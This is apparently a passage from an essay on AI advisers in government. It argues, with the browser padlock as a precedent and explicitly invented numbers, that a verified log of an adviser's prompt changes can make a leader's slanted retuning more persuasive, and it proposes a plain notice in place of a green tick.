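An intact log can also make slanted advice more persuasive. Ministers who would have questioned an assessment may accept it because its record is marked as verified, even if the leader openly authorised the slant, asked a leading question or chose a model whose output already favoured the leader's view.

Website security has had this problem for years. Browsers used to show a padlock when a connection was encrypted and the site had a valid certificate. The padlock didn't mean that the site's owner was honest, and criminals could get certificates for fake shops. Google reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its research correctly understood the padlock, and Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon that year.

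If ministers misread a verified log in the same way, the leader gains more from retuning. Suppose a slanted assessment persuades the cabinet 50% of the time without a record and 80% with one. The benefit to the leader then rises from 1 to 1.6, so the chance of a revolt has to exceed 16% instead of 10% to deter retuning.

Whether the record does more good than harm then depends on who does most of the tampering. Suppose that over several years aides slant 20 assessments and the leader slants 10. Without a record, the cabinet follows half of them and makes 15 bad decisions. If the record stops nine tenths of the aides' tampering and none of the leader's, 12 slanted assessments remain. The cabinet now follows 80% of these and makes about 10 bad decisions. But if the aides had slanted only five assessments, the record would raise the number of bad decisions from 7.5 to 8.4.

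The numbers are invented, but the risk is real enough to affect the design. Ministers should see a plain notice instead of a green tick, saying that the adviser's files match the log, that someone changed the prompt on 3 March on the leader's authority, and that nobody has tested the new version's advice on ports. The agency that runs the display would probably prefer the tick, so ministers should settle the wording before the adviser enters service.
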